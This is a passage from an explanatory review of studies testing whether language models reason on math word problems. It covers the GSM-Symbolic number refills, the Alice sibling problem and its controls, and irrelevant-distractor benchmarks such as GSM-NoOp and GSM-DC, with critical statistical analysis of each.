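Phi-2 is the clearest example. With the original prompt, it solved 60.0% of the original problems and 39.7% of the refilled ones. When it wrote Python, it solved 63.0% and 66.6%. It could evidently choose the right operations for the refilled problems but made mistakes carrying them out. Długosz and colleagues therefore attribute the drop to its arithmetic. However, Phi-2 also left many questions unanswered with the original prompt, and its accuracy still dropped after adjusting for number load.

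For **Gemma-2b**, headings that list the quantities removed the drop on refilled problems, but mostly because the model got worse at the originals. Between the two reworded prompts, its score on the originals fell from 21.0% to 12.0%, while its score on refilled problems rose from 10.9% to 14.5%. This is evidence against the suggestion that the model has trouble keeping track of which number belongs to which object, since a layout that helped with that should not lower its score on the originals.

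Llama-3-8B performed poorly with the new formats. With the reworded solutions, it solved only 21% of the original problems, down from 55%, and it often returned nothing. Długosz and colleagues use the metaphor of a person failing at two tasks at once, here handling the unfamiliar format and solving the problem.

Gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B had a significant drop only with the original prompt, and number size did not explain it. The only explanation the researchers could find was that these two models reproduce patterns learnt from training data. But when the prompt's solutions and headings were reworded, Gemma-2-9b's score on refilled problems rose from 61.1% to 71.2%, close to its 72.0% on the originals. The model therefore seems to have had a sound procedure for some refilled problems that it did not use with the original prompt. This differs from the failed-recognition account, in which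 a model mistakes the problem for a different one, because Gemma-2-9b did not make that mistake.

The researchers present all of these as hypotheses that need checking inside the networks, and they cannot rule out that some models are just very sensitive to formatting. Even so, when Python did the arithmetic, most of the eight models set up the refilled problems about as well as the originals. This is evidence against the idea that new numbers commonly disrupt these models' reasoning. However, setting up a familiar problem with new values requires only a memorized procedure, so this does not show that the models could reason about an unfamiliar problem.

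### What 100 originals cannot show

A drop that is not statistically significant can still be real. In the rerun by Długosz and colleagues, the smallest significant drop was 6.9 points, while drops of 6.7 and 7.1 points in two other models were not significant. If the true effect is around 5 points, as the average suggests, a test of this size will usually miss it in any one model. For Gemma2-27b-it, the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.14 to 1.81, so the data are compatible with the new values cutting the odds of success to about a seventh or nearly doubling them.

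Using all 1,319 GSM8K test problems as templates would make the margin of error about 3.6 times smaller. Generating more instances from the same templates would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the original problems, and each template has only one. A second control would be to draw new values with the same number of digits as the old ones, which would separate the effect of memorised answers from that of harder arithmetic. A model's average over random instances is also a poor guide to its worst case, so other researchers have searched for the hardest instance of a template.

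Długosz and colleagues' results are also limited to open models with fewer than 30 billion parameters. They took all of these from the original study and deliberately left out newer ones. The drop was already negligible for GPT-4o in 2024. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (March 2026), which reran 1,000 of the questions on GPT-4o and two of Anthropic's Claude models, treats the benchmark as saturated, meaning that the best models now score too high on it to be distinguished.

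Newer models can still lose accuracy when an edit changes more than names and numbers. *GSM-SEM* (2026) reports results for GSM8K problems whose meaning was also changed. Depending on the setting of a filter on the generated problems, accuracy fell by 1.1% to 14.0% for Grok 3 and by 2.8% to 12.2% for GPT-4.1. Grok 3's drop at the mildest setting was not statistically significant. Because the edits changed meaning too, these losses do not show that new numbers alone would lower either model's accuracy.

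## A simple family problem tested with matched controls

Changing only the numbers in a short question took GPT-4 from almost always wrong to almost always right. In the question, Alice has N brothers and M sisters, and the model must say how many sisters her brother has. *Detecting generalization deficits in large language and reasoning models* tested dozens of models on this question, called the Alice in Wonderland problem. Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues first posted the study in 2024 and published the journal version in January 2026.

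Alice and her brother have the same parents, so his sisters are Alice and her M sisters. The answer is M + 1, regardless of the number of brothers. If Alice has 3 brothers and 6 sisters, her brother has 7 sisters. The usual mistake is to answer 6, which leaves out Alice.

Larger numbers may explain part of the accuracy drop on GSM-Symbolic, but they can hardly matter here, where the hardest sum is 6 + 1. *Alice in Wonderland* (Nezhurina, Cipolina-Kun and colleagues, 2024), an earlier and longer version of the study, also tested the question with 60 added to every number. Average accuracy fell for most models, but it also varied widely between versions of the question with small numbers.

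### Accuracy on four versions

The four main versions give Alice 3 brothers and 6 sisters (correct answer 7), 4 brothers and 2 sisters (3), 1 brother and 4 sisters (5), or 4 brothers and 1 sister (2). Nezhurina and colleagues combined each version with several prompts. One simply asked for a solution, another told the model to think carefully and check its work, and another allowed no text except the answer. They collected at least 30 answers for each combination of model, version and prompt.

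With the prompts that let models show their working, GPT-4o averaged 59% correct, Claude 3 Opus 51% and GPT-4 48%. The other conventional models (those without extra training for reasoning) stayed below 40%, and several never answered correctly. Many of these had high scores on GSM8K. The averages in this table differ a little from the figures above because they include the prompt that allowed no working.

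| Model | GSM8K | Alice problem |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 65 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.0 | 43 |
| GPT-4 | 92.0 | 37 |
| Llama 2 70B | 56.8 | 30 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93.0 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 92.3 | 1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 88.9 | 0 |
| Command R+ | 70.7 | 0 |

(Accuracy in per cent.)

Accuracy varied widely between versions of the problem, which the averages do not show. GPT-4 was right nearly every time when Alice had 4 brothers and 1 sister, and almost never when she had 4 sisters and 1 brother. This happened with all three kinds of prompt. GPT-4o's accuracy differed by 67 percentage points between its best and worst versions. Accuracy measured on 30 answers has a standard error of at most √(0.5 × 0.5 / 30), or about 9 points, and the difference between two such measurements has a standard error of at most 13 points, so chance does not explain GPT-4o's gap.

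Nezhurina and colleagues contrast this gap with GPT-4o's 7-point range on GSM-Symbolic, and suggest that contamination may be hiding the same weakness there. But each GSM-Symbolic score is an average across 100 different questions, so swings on single questions mostly cancel out, whereas each score here comes from asking one question repeatedly.

The swings may also exaggerate how differently a model handles the four versions. A setting called temperature controls how often a program picks a less probable continuation. At temperature T, it raises the probability of each option to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Nezhurina and colleagues used T = 0.1, which makes the power 10. Suppose that a single word in the working decides between M + 1 and M, and that the model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. The program then picks M + 1 with probability

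0.6¹⁰ / (0.6¹⁰ + 0.4¹⁰) ≈ 0.98.

With 40% and 60% instead, the result is 0.02. A modest change in the model's leaning could therefore cause a swing from near 0 to near 100%. The researchers report that other settings did not change the main pattern, so this is probably not the whole explanation.

### Three control questions

A model could get the Alice problem wrong by adding incorrectly, by lacking the information that siblings have their other siblings in common, or by failing to infer from "she" that Alice is a girl. To test these explanations, the researchers kept the form of the sentence about Alice's family and changed the question after it.

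In one control, the question is how many brothers Alice's sister has. The answer is N, which the text gives. The solver has to understand that Alice and her sister have the same brothers, but doesn't have to calculate anything. A model that just copied the number of brothers would also pass.

Another asks how many siblings Alice has, which is N + M, not counting Alice herself. This tests whether the model chooses addition and carries it out correctly.

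The closest control asks how many girls there are in total. The answer is M + 1, as in the original, and the solver must work out that Alice is a girl and add her to her sisters. Two of the four versions describe the family in the same words as the original, including the one with 4 sisters and 1 brother, which GPT-4 almost never solved.

Most models scored close to 100% on all three controls, and the swings in accuracy mostly disappeared. Even Command R+, a Cohere model that never solved the original problem, did well on them. NuminaMath-7B was a partial exception. This small model had won a July 2024 competition for AI systems by solving 29 of 50 olympiad-level problems, yet it scored near 0 on the Alice problem. It did much better on the controls, but its accuracy on the question about girls still varied strongly with the numbers in the problem.

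So most of the models did not fail because they had trouble reading the numbers, adding them, or knowing that Alice is a girl. But none of the controls requires the solver to take the brother's position and count Alice as a sister. The question about Alice's sister does change position, but both girls have the same number of brothers, so a solver who answers for Alice instead still gets it right. The question about siblings stays with Alice, and the one about girls doesn't depend on anyone's position.

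Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that the models fail to infer the structure that all four versions share. The change of position remains a simpler possible explanation. Asking whether Alice is one of her brother's sisters, as a yes-or-no question, would test it more directly. A model might also get each step right separately but fail to combine them.

### A missing step or an unused one

On the missing-procedure account, a model has no general way to switch from one person's perspective to another's, so it gives Alice's count. On the failed-recognition account, it can switch but treats the question as being about Alice's own sisters. Both accounts predict the answer M, which was the usual wrong answer from the better models. When Alice had 4 sisters and 1 brother, most of their answers were 4. In one such answer, Claude 3 Opus reasoned that all of Alice's sisters are also her brother's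 sisters, concluded that he has 4, and added that it could find no mistake. Because the same wrong answer recurred, random errors are an unlikely cause, and a majority vote over many answers would not help.

The larger models sometimes wrote fully correct working. In one answer, Claude 3 Opus first counted only Alice's sisters as her brother's sisters, then corrected itself to include Alice. Nezhurina and colleagues describe the ability as present but fragile, which is closer to failing to use a procedure than to lacking one.

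Two experiments in the 2024 version of the study support that reading. In one, Nezhurina and colleagues added the words "Alice is female", which repeat what "she" already conveys. Average accuracy rose for most models that had solved at least some of the originals, with especially clear gains for Llama 3 70B and Qwen 2 72B. These models could not have learned a method from three redundant words, so they must already have had some useful ability that the original wording did not bring out. Even with the added words, GPT-4o's accuracy still fell heavily on two of the four versions, though it was right nearly every time on the other two.

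In the other experiment, the researchers asked models to restate the problem as a database, with a query that returns the answer. Mixtral 8x22B, an open model from Mistral AI, wrote correct queries for the family with 4 sisters and 1 brother, but then answered 4. When the researchers showed it only the queries and asked what they would return, it usually answered 5. When they included its own explanation, it often went wrong again. This supports the failed-recognition account, because removing the suspected source of interference usually restored the right answer. However, the evidence comes from one model, and GPT-4o, which was far better at the original problem, failed to write correct queries.

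Other results suggest that the models lack a general method. When letters replaced the numbers, so that the right answer was the formula M + 1, GPT-4o's accuracy fell below 5% and Claude 3 Opus's below 10%. A model with a general method should be able to write this formula, although doing so is a somewhat different task from giving a number.

The researchers also gave a few solved examples to base models, which have not been trained to follow instructions. These models then solved new instances easily. But when asked how many brothers Alice's sister has, they still added one, although she has the same N brothers as Alice. They had learned a procedure from the examples that worked only for the original question.

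A context-shifted version replaces the family with a group of friends. Alice has 3 male and 6 female friends, everyone mentioned is friends with everyone else, and nobody has other friends. How many female friends does one of the male friends have? The answer is again M + 1, or 7. Accuracy still varied widely with the numbers, and models from the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families did very badly. The new setting should have helped if memory of a familiar riddle about sisters had caused the failures, so on the whole such a memory does not seem to have misled these models. One answer to the original problem, from Llama 3 70B, does begin "A classic lateral thinking puzzle!" and then counts Alice as her own sister. But the results fit better with the idea that the models had only partly learned to switch from Alice's point of view to another person's, and that small cues could bring out or suppress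 this ability.

### Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the extended version

Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024, a month after the researchers made the problem public. It was right essentially every time on three of the four versions, and it did just as well when Bob took Alice's place. The researchers then tried an extended version they had not yet published. In it, Alice has 3 sisters and a brother called Bob, who has 6 brothers, and the question is how many brothers Alice has. The answer is 7, counting Bob and his 6 brothers. Accuracy fell steeply on this version and again varied with the numbers.

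Nezhurina and colleagues suspect that the original problem was in the model's training data. To test whether this could produce such a pattern, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, which scored near 0 on the original, on generated instances of the problem mixed with general instructions. It then scored close to 100% on most versions of the original and of the version with Bob, but still did poorly on the extended one. So what this small model learned transferred to a new name but not to a different description of the family.

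The experiment shows that contamination could have caused the pattern in Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but there are reasons to doubt that it did. A month is a short time for a new problem to get into the training of a model about to be released. Claude 3 Opus, which came out in March 2024, before the problem was public, also solved about half of the originals and did badly on the extended version, so that version may just be harder for this family of models.

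The wording of the extended question also mattered. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better when the question was about Bob's sisters than when it was about Alice's brothers. Qwen 2 72B showed the same difference, although it had done poorly on the original problem and so had probably not been trained on it.

### Reasoning models

The researchers tested reasoning models on the version with friends and two harder versions, one about how many cousins Alice's sister has and the other about two overlapping groups of colleagues. They left out the original and extended versions, which might by then have been in the training data. Averaged over the three versions used, o1-preview and o3-mini scored above 70%, while the largest conventional models scored below 20%.

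The next table compares accuracy on the version with friends and on MATH-500, a set of much harder competition problems. The "distilled" models and s1.1-32B were trained on worked solutions from a DeepSeek reasoning model, with only about 1,000 examples for s1.1-32B.

| Model | MATH-500 | Friends version |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1-32B | 89.0 | 69.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 97.3 | 58.8 |
| Distilled Llama 70B | 94.5 | 53.7 |
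| o1-mini | 90.0 | 52.9 |
| Distilled Llama 8B | 89.1 | 15.0 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 94.3 | 0.3 |

(Accuracy in per cent.)

Training for reasoning raised average accuracy, but accuracy still varied widely between versions of the same question. DeepSeek-R1 was right nearly every time when Alice had 1 female friend, but 20% of the time when she had 6. On the question about colleagues, o3-mini's accuracy ranged from above 90% to below 10%. The strongest model, o1-preview, scored close to 100% on every version of the question about cousins, but ranged from above 80% to below 60% on the one about colleagues.

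The distilled Qwen model's near-zero score is hard to explain by slips, which would leave some right answers. The model must have made much the same mistake every time. Its size was not the obstacle, since s1.1-32B also started from a Qwen 2.5 model of the same size.

DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini were both released in January 2025, so these figures can't be used to predict how models from late 2026 would do. A high score from a newer model on the original problem would also be weak evidence of better reasoning, because the problem and its answer have been public since 2024.

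### Are the versions equally hard?

Nezhurina and colleagues assume that changing the numbers does not change the difficulty. That is true for anyone who already knows the answer is M + 1, but it may not be true for a solver who still has to work that out. In most of the swings described above, the models did best when M was 1 and worst when it was 4 or 6. GPT-4, DeepSeek-R1, o3-mini and o1-preview all fit this pattern, and the only version of the original problem that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet trouble had 6 sisters. With one sister, there are only two girls to track, and a model may be more likely to list them than to copy a number from the text.

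The version with colleagues offers a more definite reason. Alice has 3 male and M female colleagues, and Bob has 2 female colleagues and 1 male one. Everyone in a group is a colleague of everyone else in it, and a woman called Matilda belongs to both groups. The question is how many female colleagues she has. In Alice's group these are Alice and the other M − 1 women, and in Bob's group there is one more, so the total is

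1 + (M − 1) + 1 = M + 1.

A solver who counts Matilda as an extra person in Alice's group gets M + 2. When Alice has only one female colleague, that colleague has to be Matilda, so the mistake is easier to avoid. When Alice has six, the problem gives no such clue. Both o3-mini and o1-preview had their best and worst scores on these two cases.

The version with 4 sisters and 1 brother has a different flaw, because adding the two numbers gives the right answer, 5. Llama 2 70B scored well on this version and near 0 on the other three, as a model that just added the numbers would. The researchers read answers from the weaker models and marked down those that were right by accident, but the coincidence makes Llama 2 70B's 30% average hard to trust.

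Nezhurina and colleagues say a key limitation is that their problems lack variety, and they propose generating a wider range automatically. Most of their conclusions are based on four or six sets of numbers and a few closely related questions, nearly all with the answer M + 1. Varying N and M separately over many more values would show whether accuracy falls steadily as M grows or changes irregularly. A steady fall would suggest a method that becomes less reliable with more people to count, while irregular changes would be stronger evidence that the models treat each version as a separate problem.

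## Irrelevant clauses added to word problems

The edits to the Alice problem changed its numbers, wording or setting. A researcher can also keep the original text and add a distractor clause, which tests whether a model can tell which facts it needs to solve the problem.

### One extra sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) added one sentence to each of 100 GSM8K problems, just before the question. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, who will be 20 in two years, so Jessica is now 24. They added that twenty years ago Claire's father was three times as old as Jessica, which does not affect the answer.

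Shi and colleagues wrote the irrelevant sentences from templates and varied them in three ways. A sentence could be on or off the problem's topic, it could mention either a stranger or a relative or neighbour of someone in the problem, and its number could be close to the problem's own numbers or far from them. The full GSM-IC collection has 58,052 problems. The researchers tested 4,000 of these, mainly on Codex, an OpenAI model of that time.

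| Prompt | Originals | With a distractor | Distractor, plus an instruction to ignore irrelevant facts | Distractor, with a majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One worked example | 95.0 | 72.4 | 77.8 | 88.1 |
| Worked example split into sub-questions | 94.0 | 77.5 | 80.6 | 93.4 |
| Worked example written as a program | 83.0 | 54.4 | 56.7 | 74.6 |
| No worked example | 44.0 | 29.0 | 30.5 | 64.3 |

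(Codex's accuracy in per cent. The majority vote takes the most common of 20 sampled answers.)

Some of the first drop probably comes from how the problems were chosen rather than from distraction. The researchers picked problems that at least one of their prompts had solved, and the prompt that scored 95% on these solved only about 60% of a wider sample. A set chosen this way includes some problems solved by luck, and almost any change to the text would make the model fail a few of them. Comparing kinds of added sentence avoids this problem because all kinds used the same 100 originals. With the first prompt, accuracy was 80.7% when the sentence was off topic, such as one about somebody's shoe size, and 63.1% when it was on topic. It mattered much less whether the added number was similar in size to those in the problem (70.2%) or far from them (74.6%).

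Shi and colleagues also found that the model solved every tested version of 6 of the 100 original problems with the first prompt and 18 with the second. These counts exaggerate the model's weakness, because each problem had about 40 versions, and random errors on only 2% of them would lower the count to about 45.

Majority voting cut the drop for the first prompt from 22.6 points to 7.9, and also raised the score on the original problems to 96.0%. Voting helps only if the right answer is the most common one, so on most of these problems Codex used a correct method more often than any single wrong one. On the Alice problem, by contrast, the better models kept repeating the same mistake.

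### The smaller kiwis

Mirzadeh and colleagues wrote distractors that were harder to dismiss. In their best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. Small kiwis are still kiwis, so the total is

44 + 58 + 88 = 190.

In a problem about counting kiwis, OpenAI's o1-mini and Meta's Llama3-8B both subtracted the five described as smaller than average and answered 185 instead of 190. The problem comes from GSM-NoOp, a dataset named for its added clauses, which call for no operation. The dataset is built on the GSM-Symbolic templates, so problems generated from those templates without the added clauses can serve as the comparison.

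| Model | Refilled problems | With a NoOp clause | Points lost | Share of accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 41.4 | 11.2 | 30.2 | 73% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 | 62.7 | 78% |
| Llama3-8b-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 56.0 | 75% |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 79.1 | 22.3 | 56.8 | 72% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 88.3 | 30.0 | 58.3 | 66% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 91.7 | 54.1 | 37.6 | 41% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 | 31.8 | 34% |
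| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 | 28.5 | 30% |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 | 15.3 | 17% |

These drops are far too large for the statistical disputes about GSM-Symbolic to matter. The paper's summary gives a maximum drop of 65%. This is Phi-3-mini's loss in percentage points from its GSM8K score. The table uses the score on the refilled problems as the baseline, which gives a loss of 62.7 points.

Mirzadeh and colleagues remark that newer models declined more than older ones. This is true of some small models if the decline is measured in percentage points. Phi-3-mini, for example, lost more points than Phi-2, but Phi-2 started at only 41% accuracy, and the two lost nearly the same share of their accuracy. The difference is larger between the small open models, which lost two thirds or more of their accuracy, and OpenAI's models, which lost between a sixth and two fifths.

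The researchers attribute these errors to models turning statements into operations without understanding them. This explanation applies the missing-procedure account to a single clause. They suggest that the training data contained similar exercises in which such a remark did require subtraction, and they report that models often treated any mention of a discount as multiplication.

### Eight worked examples

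Two follow-up experiments tested whether changing the eight worked examples in the prompt would help the models. In the first, all eight were versions of the question the model had to answer, with different names and numbers and without the distractor, so the prompt contained every step the model needed. In the second, the examples were eight other GSM-NoOp questions, each with a solution that ignored the distractor.

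Neither change meaningfully improved the accuracy of the models the paper focuses on. With examples of the same question, their accuracy stayed within the normal variation between test sets. With examples whose solutions ignored distractors, Llama-3-8B's accuracy stayed the same and Phi-3's fell slightly. Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that because the examples already contained the reasoning, a model that still went wrong must have a deeper problem than a prompt can fix.

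However, the first experiment fits poorly with the pattern-matching explanation. A model that copied steps from the most similar text would have copied them from the eight examples and got the right answer. Some models with much lower GSM8K scores did improve greatly in this experiment, perhaps because they were copying. The researchers call this improvement notable but do not explain it. The models that failed had reacted to the new clause. After eight versions of the question without it, the clause looks as if somebody added it for a reason.

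The second experiment is harder to explain away because its examples showed that such clauses do not affect the answer. But the paper reports results for only two small models, and Shi and colleagues got a different result on GSM-IC, where replacing the one worked example with a version that contained a distractor raised Codex's accuracy from 72.4% to 76.8%.

### May a reader assume that a stated fact matters?

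The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that people interpret one another on the assumption that speakers are cooperating, and one of the maxims he listed is to be relevant. A listener who hears a fact with no obvious use therefore looks for one. School exercises strengthen the habit, because nearly every number in them is there to be used. On this objection, a model that subtracts the five small kiwis is treating them as relevant, perhaps as a sign that Oliver threw them away. The answer is then a reasonable reading of an odd question, and is weak evidence about whether the model can reason.

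The test works less well when the added clause could be read as relevant. Another GSM-NoOp problem asks how much more ten loaves of sourdough at $9 each cost than ten muffins at $3 each, if the buyers plan to donate three of the loaves and two of the muffins. The expected answer is $60, but both o1 models left out the donated items and answered $39. Donating the items doesn't change what they cost, but the word "if" ties the donation to the question, so the models' reading is defensible.

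The kiwi problem gives the objection less support, since someone who wanted five kiwis left out would normally say what happened to them. A third problem gives it even less. Liam buys school supplies with listed prices totalling $291, and the question is how much he should pay now, given that prices were 10% lower last year because of inflation. o1-preview calculated last year's prices and answered $261.90. No reading of the question has Liam paying last year's prices today, though a cooperative reader might well look for a use for the 10%.

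The objection that models assume every fact matters also cannot explain some of the GSM-IC errors. In one problem, Maria buys $8 bars of soap that last two months each, so a year's supply costs $48. Shi and colleagues added that every ten months her neighbour buys shampoo and moisturizer. With three different prompts, the model answered $96, $960 and $192. The $960 answer used the neighbour's ten months. The other two did not, but they mishandled how long a bar lasts, which the model had got right before the sentence was added.

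If models use the extra fact only because they expect facts to be relevant, telling them that some may not be should remove the problem. The instruction in the first table comes closest to testing this directly. When told to feel free to ignore irrelevant information, Codex regained about a quarter of the lost accuracy with the first prompt and less with the others. The assumption of relevance may therefore explain part of the drop, but Codex, a model from 2022, may also have been bad at following instructions.

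### The March 2026 audit

A March 2026 rerun of GSM-Symbolic tested the objection more thoroughly. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a distractor for each of 1,000 refilled problems, guided by the three examples published in the original paper. This produced 945 usable clauses. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then labeled each clause as truly irrelevant, ambiguous or actually relevant. GPT-5.5 labeled only 117 of the 945 as truly irrelevant.

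On the unfiltered clauses, accuracy fell by about as much as it had in 2024. On the filtered set of 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points for GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5, and none of these drops was statistically significant. GPT-4o's result matters most because it lost 31.8 points in the original study. The researchers conclude that the models had been making a sensible guess about what the writer meant.

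Some of the rejected clauses change the problem. One stated that, on review, three of a basketball player's baskets counted for two points instead of three. A model that adjusts the total for this is right to differ from the answer key, which is incorrect. But the audit also rejected clauses that most careful readers would ignore, such as an item's sale price last month or the weight of the same bags last season. These closely resemble the inflation clause that misled o1-preview.

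The audit may be circular because the auditor is also a language model. If language models tend to misread remarks about last month's prices, the auditor will label those remarks ambiguous, and the tested models will get the problems containing them wrong. Excluding those problems would then eliminate the drop in accuracy, even if the misreading were a real failure. This would show that models agree about which clauses are confusing, but not whether those clauses should confuse them. Labels from people would settle the question, but the audit had none.

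The two auditors also agreed poorly, at least on the face of it. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the level of chance, was 0.32 between the two auditors. But GPT-5.5 kept 12% of the clauses and Claude Opus kept 36%, and with rates that far apart kappa cannot go much above 0.4, even if Opus kept every clause that GPT-5.5 kept. If the 0.32 refers to decisions to keep or drop a clause, Opus kept nearly nine in ten of the clauses that GPT-5.5 kept, so the auditors differed mainly in how strict they were. The drops in accuracy were indistinguishable from zero with either auditor's selection, and Opus's selection contained about 340 clauses.

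Sampling error is a smaller worry. If a model solves 95% of problems, its measured accuracy on 117 of them has a standard error of 2 points, so the audit could have missed a true drop of 4 or 5 points, but not one of 30.

Some of the remaining clauses were hard to ignore. One added a 15% discount on purchases of 50 or more to a problem where the customer bought fewer. A model that applied every discount mentioned would have failed that problem. The audit is therefore good evidence against the claim that current models blindly convert statements into operations. It is weaker evidence that the 2024 failures came from reasonable readings of the problems, because nobody outside Apple can check how many of the original clauses were ambiguous.

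### The same number in a harmless clause

Qu and Gomes (2026) rebuilt GSM-NoOp in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*. Claude Opus 4.7 proposed three distractors for each template, and a person chose one that did not affect the answer but could plausibly mislead. The researchers then read a random sample of the finished problems to confirm that the distractors met both criteria.

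They also wrote two neutral clauses as controls. One contained the same number as the distractor, in a descriptive remark that suggested no calculation, and the other contained no number. The last column of the table gives the loss on Apple's P1 problems, where the solver needs the added clause.

| Model | Neutral clause, no number | Neutral clause, same number | Distractor clause | Needed clause |
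|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 5.2 | 17.1 | 3.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.3 | 7.6 | 30.3 | 9.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.5 | 2.1 | 15.6 | 4.0 |

(Accuracy lost, in percentage points, when the models wrote out their working.)

Extra length barely hurt performance and an extra number hurt it somewhat, but most of the loss came from the clause's meaning. This fits the relevance objection, since readers look for a use for a fact only when it could have one. It fits Mirzadeh and colleagues' account about as well, because a remark that resembles a subtraction is also the kind that would trigger a learned subtraction.

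The last two columns show that all three models did better with a clause that required another calculation than with one that required none. They could evidently work a new fact into a solution but were poor at ignoring an irrelevant one. This suggests that their errors came more from a bias towards using everything in the text than from an inability to carry out the steps.

How far a model's score drops also depends on who writes the clauses. Gemma-2-9B lost 56.8 points on Apple's version and 30.3 on the rebuilt set. The clauses may not account for the whole difference, because Apple's prompts contained eight worked examples and the rebuilt set's contained none. Even so, a single figure for how much distractors lower a model's score means little without the clauses used.

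### Rules that settle what is irrelevant

All of these studies rely on somebody's judgement that a clause does not matter. In *Cutting Through the Noise*, Anantheswaran, Gupta and colleagues (2024) tried to reduce this reliance with rules. An added quantity could not depend on, share a unit with, or reveal anything new about any quantity in the original problem. In one of their problems, Dave carries nine trays at a time and has to collect 17 from one table and 55 from another, which takes eight trips. The added text gives a distance in metres and a time in seconds.

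The extra numbers have units that do not match, so there is no sensible way to use them. Nine models still lost about 26% of their accuracy on average, from 16% for Gemini-1.5 Pro to about 42% for Qwen-1.5. The comparison is inexact, though, because most of the published percentages for the simpler problems fit sets of 80 original and 61 altered problems, which cannot match one to one. When the researchers had a model add clauses to GSM8K under the same rules, the loss was mostly between 2 and 6 points. Training three small models on problems with distractors raised their accuracy on such problems by about 8 points.

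Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, built GSM-DC, a collection of problems generated from graphs. Each node in a graph is a quantity, and each arrow shows that one quantity depends on another. A program picks a chain of quantities that leads to the answer, attaches other quantities that the chain never uses, turns every node into a sentence and shuffles the sentences.

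One of the easiest problems states that the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets and that the Science Park has one more Zion Market than that. The question is how many Zion Markets the Science Park has, and the answer is 4. A third sentence, about the markets on the Engineering Campus, is a distractor. The hard version surrounds the same two facts with more than a dozen others. The relevance objection is much weaker here because anyone who traces the question back through the statements can see which ones don't matter, though a reader may still expect all of them to.

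Yang and colleagues scored the models' working as well as their answers. Path accuracy requires a solution to include every quantity it needs and no others. Step accuracy also requires every calculation to be correct. On five-step problems, step accuracy fell from 43% with one distractor to 19% with fifteen for xAI's Grok-3-Beta, and from 26% to 2% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1.

Those figures understate how often the models answered correctly, because both measures count a solution as a failure if it works out an unneeded quantity, even when the final answer is right. The researchers report that the accuracy of the final answers held up better. That measure is also flawed, because a guess is right one time in five. All the arithmetic is modulo 5, meaning that only the remainder after dividing by 5 is kept, so 4 × 4 gives 1. This unusual arithmetic may also partly explain why GPT-4.1 did so badly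 with a single distractor, but it cannot explain the fall from 26% to 2%, because it was the same throughout.

The researchers also fit a power law in which the error rate is proportional to m^δ, where m is the number of distractors. They report that Grok-3-Beta's δ rises from 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step ones, and conclude that distractors do more harm in longer problems. The value of 0.49 does not match the step accuracies above, where the error rate rises from 57% to 81% as m goes from 1 to 15. That implies a δ of about 0.13, so the fit may refer to a different measure.

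### Training with distractors

GSM-DC can supply any number of problems, so researchers can also use it to compare what models learn from problems with and without distractors. Yang and colleagues trained copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, on 30,000 problems each. The training problems had up to 15 steps and the test problems up to 22.

| Distractors in training | Up to 15 steps, no distractors | Up to 15 steps, distractors | 16 to 22 steps, no distractors | 16 to 22 steps, distractors |
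|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0 | 35.9 | 17.1 | 13.2 |
| Few | 67.3 | 64.8 | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Medium | 69.4 | 65.8 | 10.0 | 7.2 |
| Many | 82.3 | 78.0 | 19.9 | 18.6 |
| Mixed | 78.1 | 73.2 | 15.6 | 15.3 |

(Step accuracy in per cent.)

The copy trained without distractors lost 46 points when the test included them. Its method worked on clean problems of the same length, and its training had never rewarded leaving a fact out. The copy trained with many distractors lost only 4 points and did just as well on clean problems. A weakness that looks fundamental can therefore come from training data in which every fact is useful, and different data can mostly remove it. Mirzadeh and colleagues also suspect that their models had trained on problems containing only the necessary information. They doubt that more examples would help, but examples with distractors helped this small model a great deal.

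On problems of more than 15 steps, even the best copy solved fewer than one in five, and distractors made almost no difference. What it had learned about picking out the relevant facts carried over to these longer problems, but its method for chaining them did not. Both accounts of failure may therefore be true of the same model, each for a different part of the task. A search that tried several possible next steps, with a second model trained to score them, raised this copy's accuracy on the longer problems with distractors from 18.6% to 24.2%.

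Distractors also seemed to interfere with the arithmetic. The copy trained on clean problems followed the right path in 41.3% of the problems with distractors, but it miscalculated in about one in eight of the problems where it did so. A copy trained with distractors miscalculated in only about one in fifty. Something similar may have happened in the problem about Maria's soap, where the neighbour's shampoo was irrelevant to the calculation that went wrong.

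The copies trained with few and medium distractors did much worse on clean problems than the copy trained without distractors. There is no obvious reason why a few extra sentences in training should lower the score by 15 points while many do not lower it, so these results are a reason for caution. The experiment also used a single small model and artificial sentences, so the details of the table may not hold for larger models trained on ordinary text.

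### What schoolchildren do with superfluous numbers

Children often fail to ignore distractors, although the claim that distractors expose a lack of understanding implies that people who understand the mathematics would ignore them. *Word problems*, a review of what makes these problems difficult, reports that superfluous information lowers students' accuracy because they believe they should use every number. Shi and colleagues cite psychological studies in which it also lowered some adults' accuracy.

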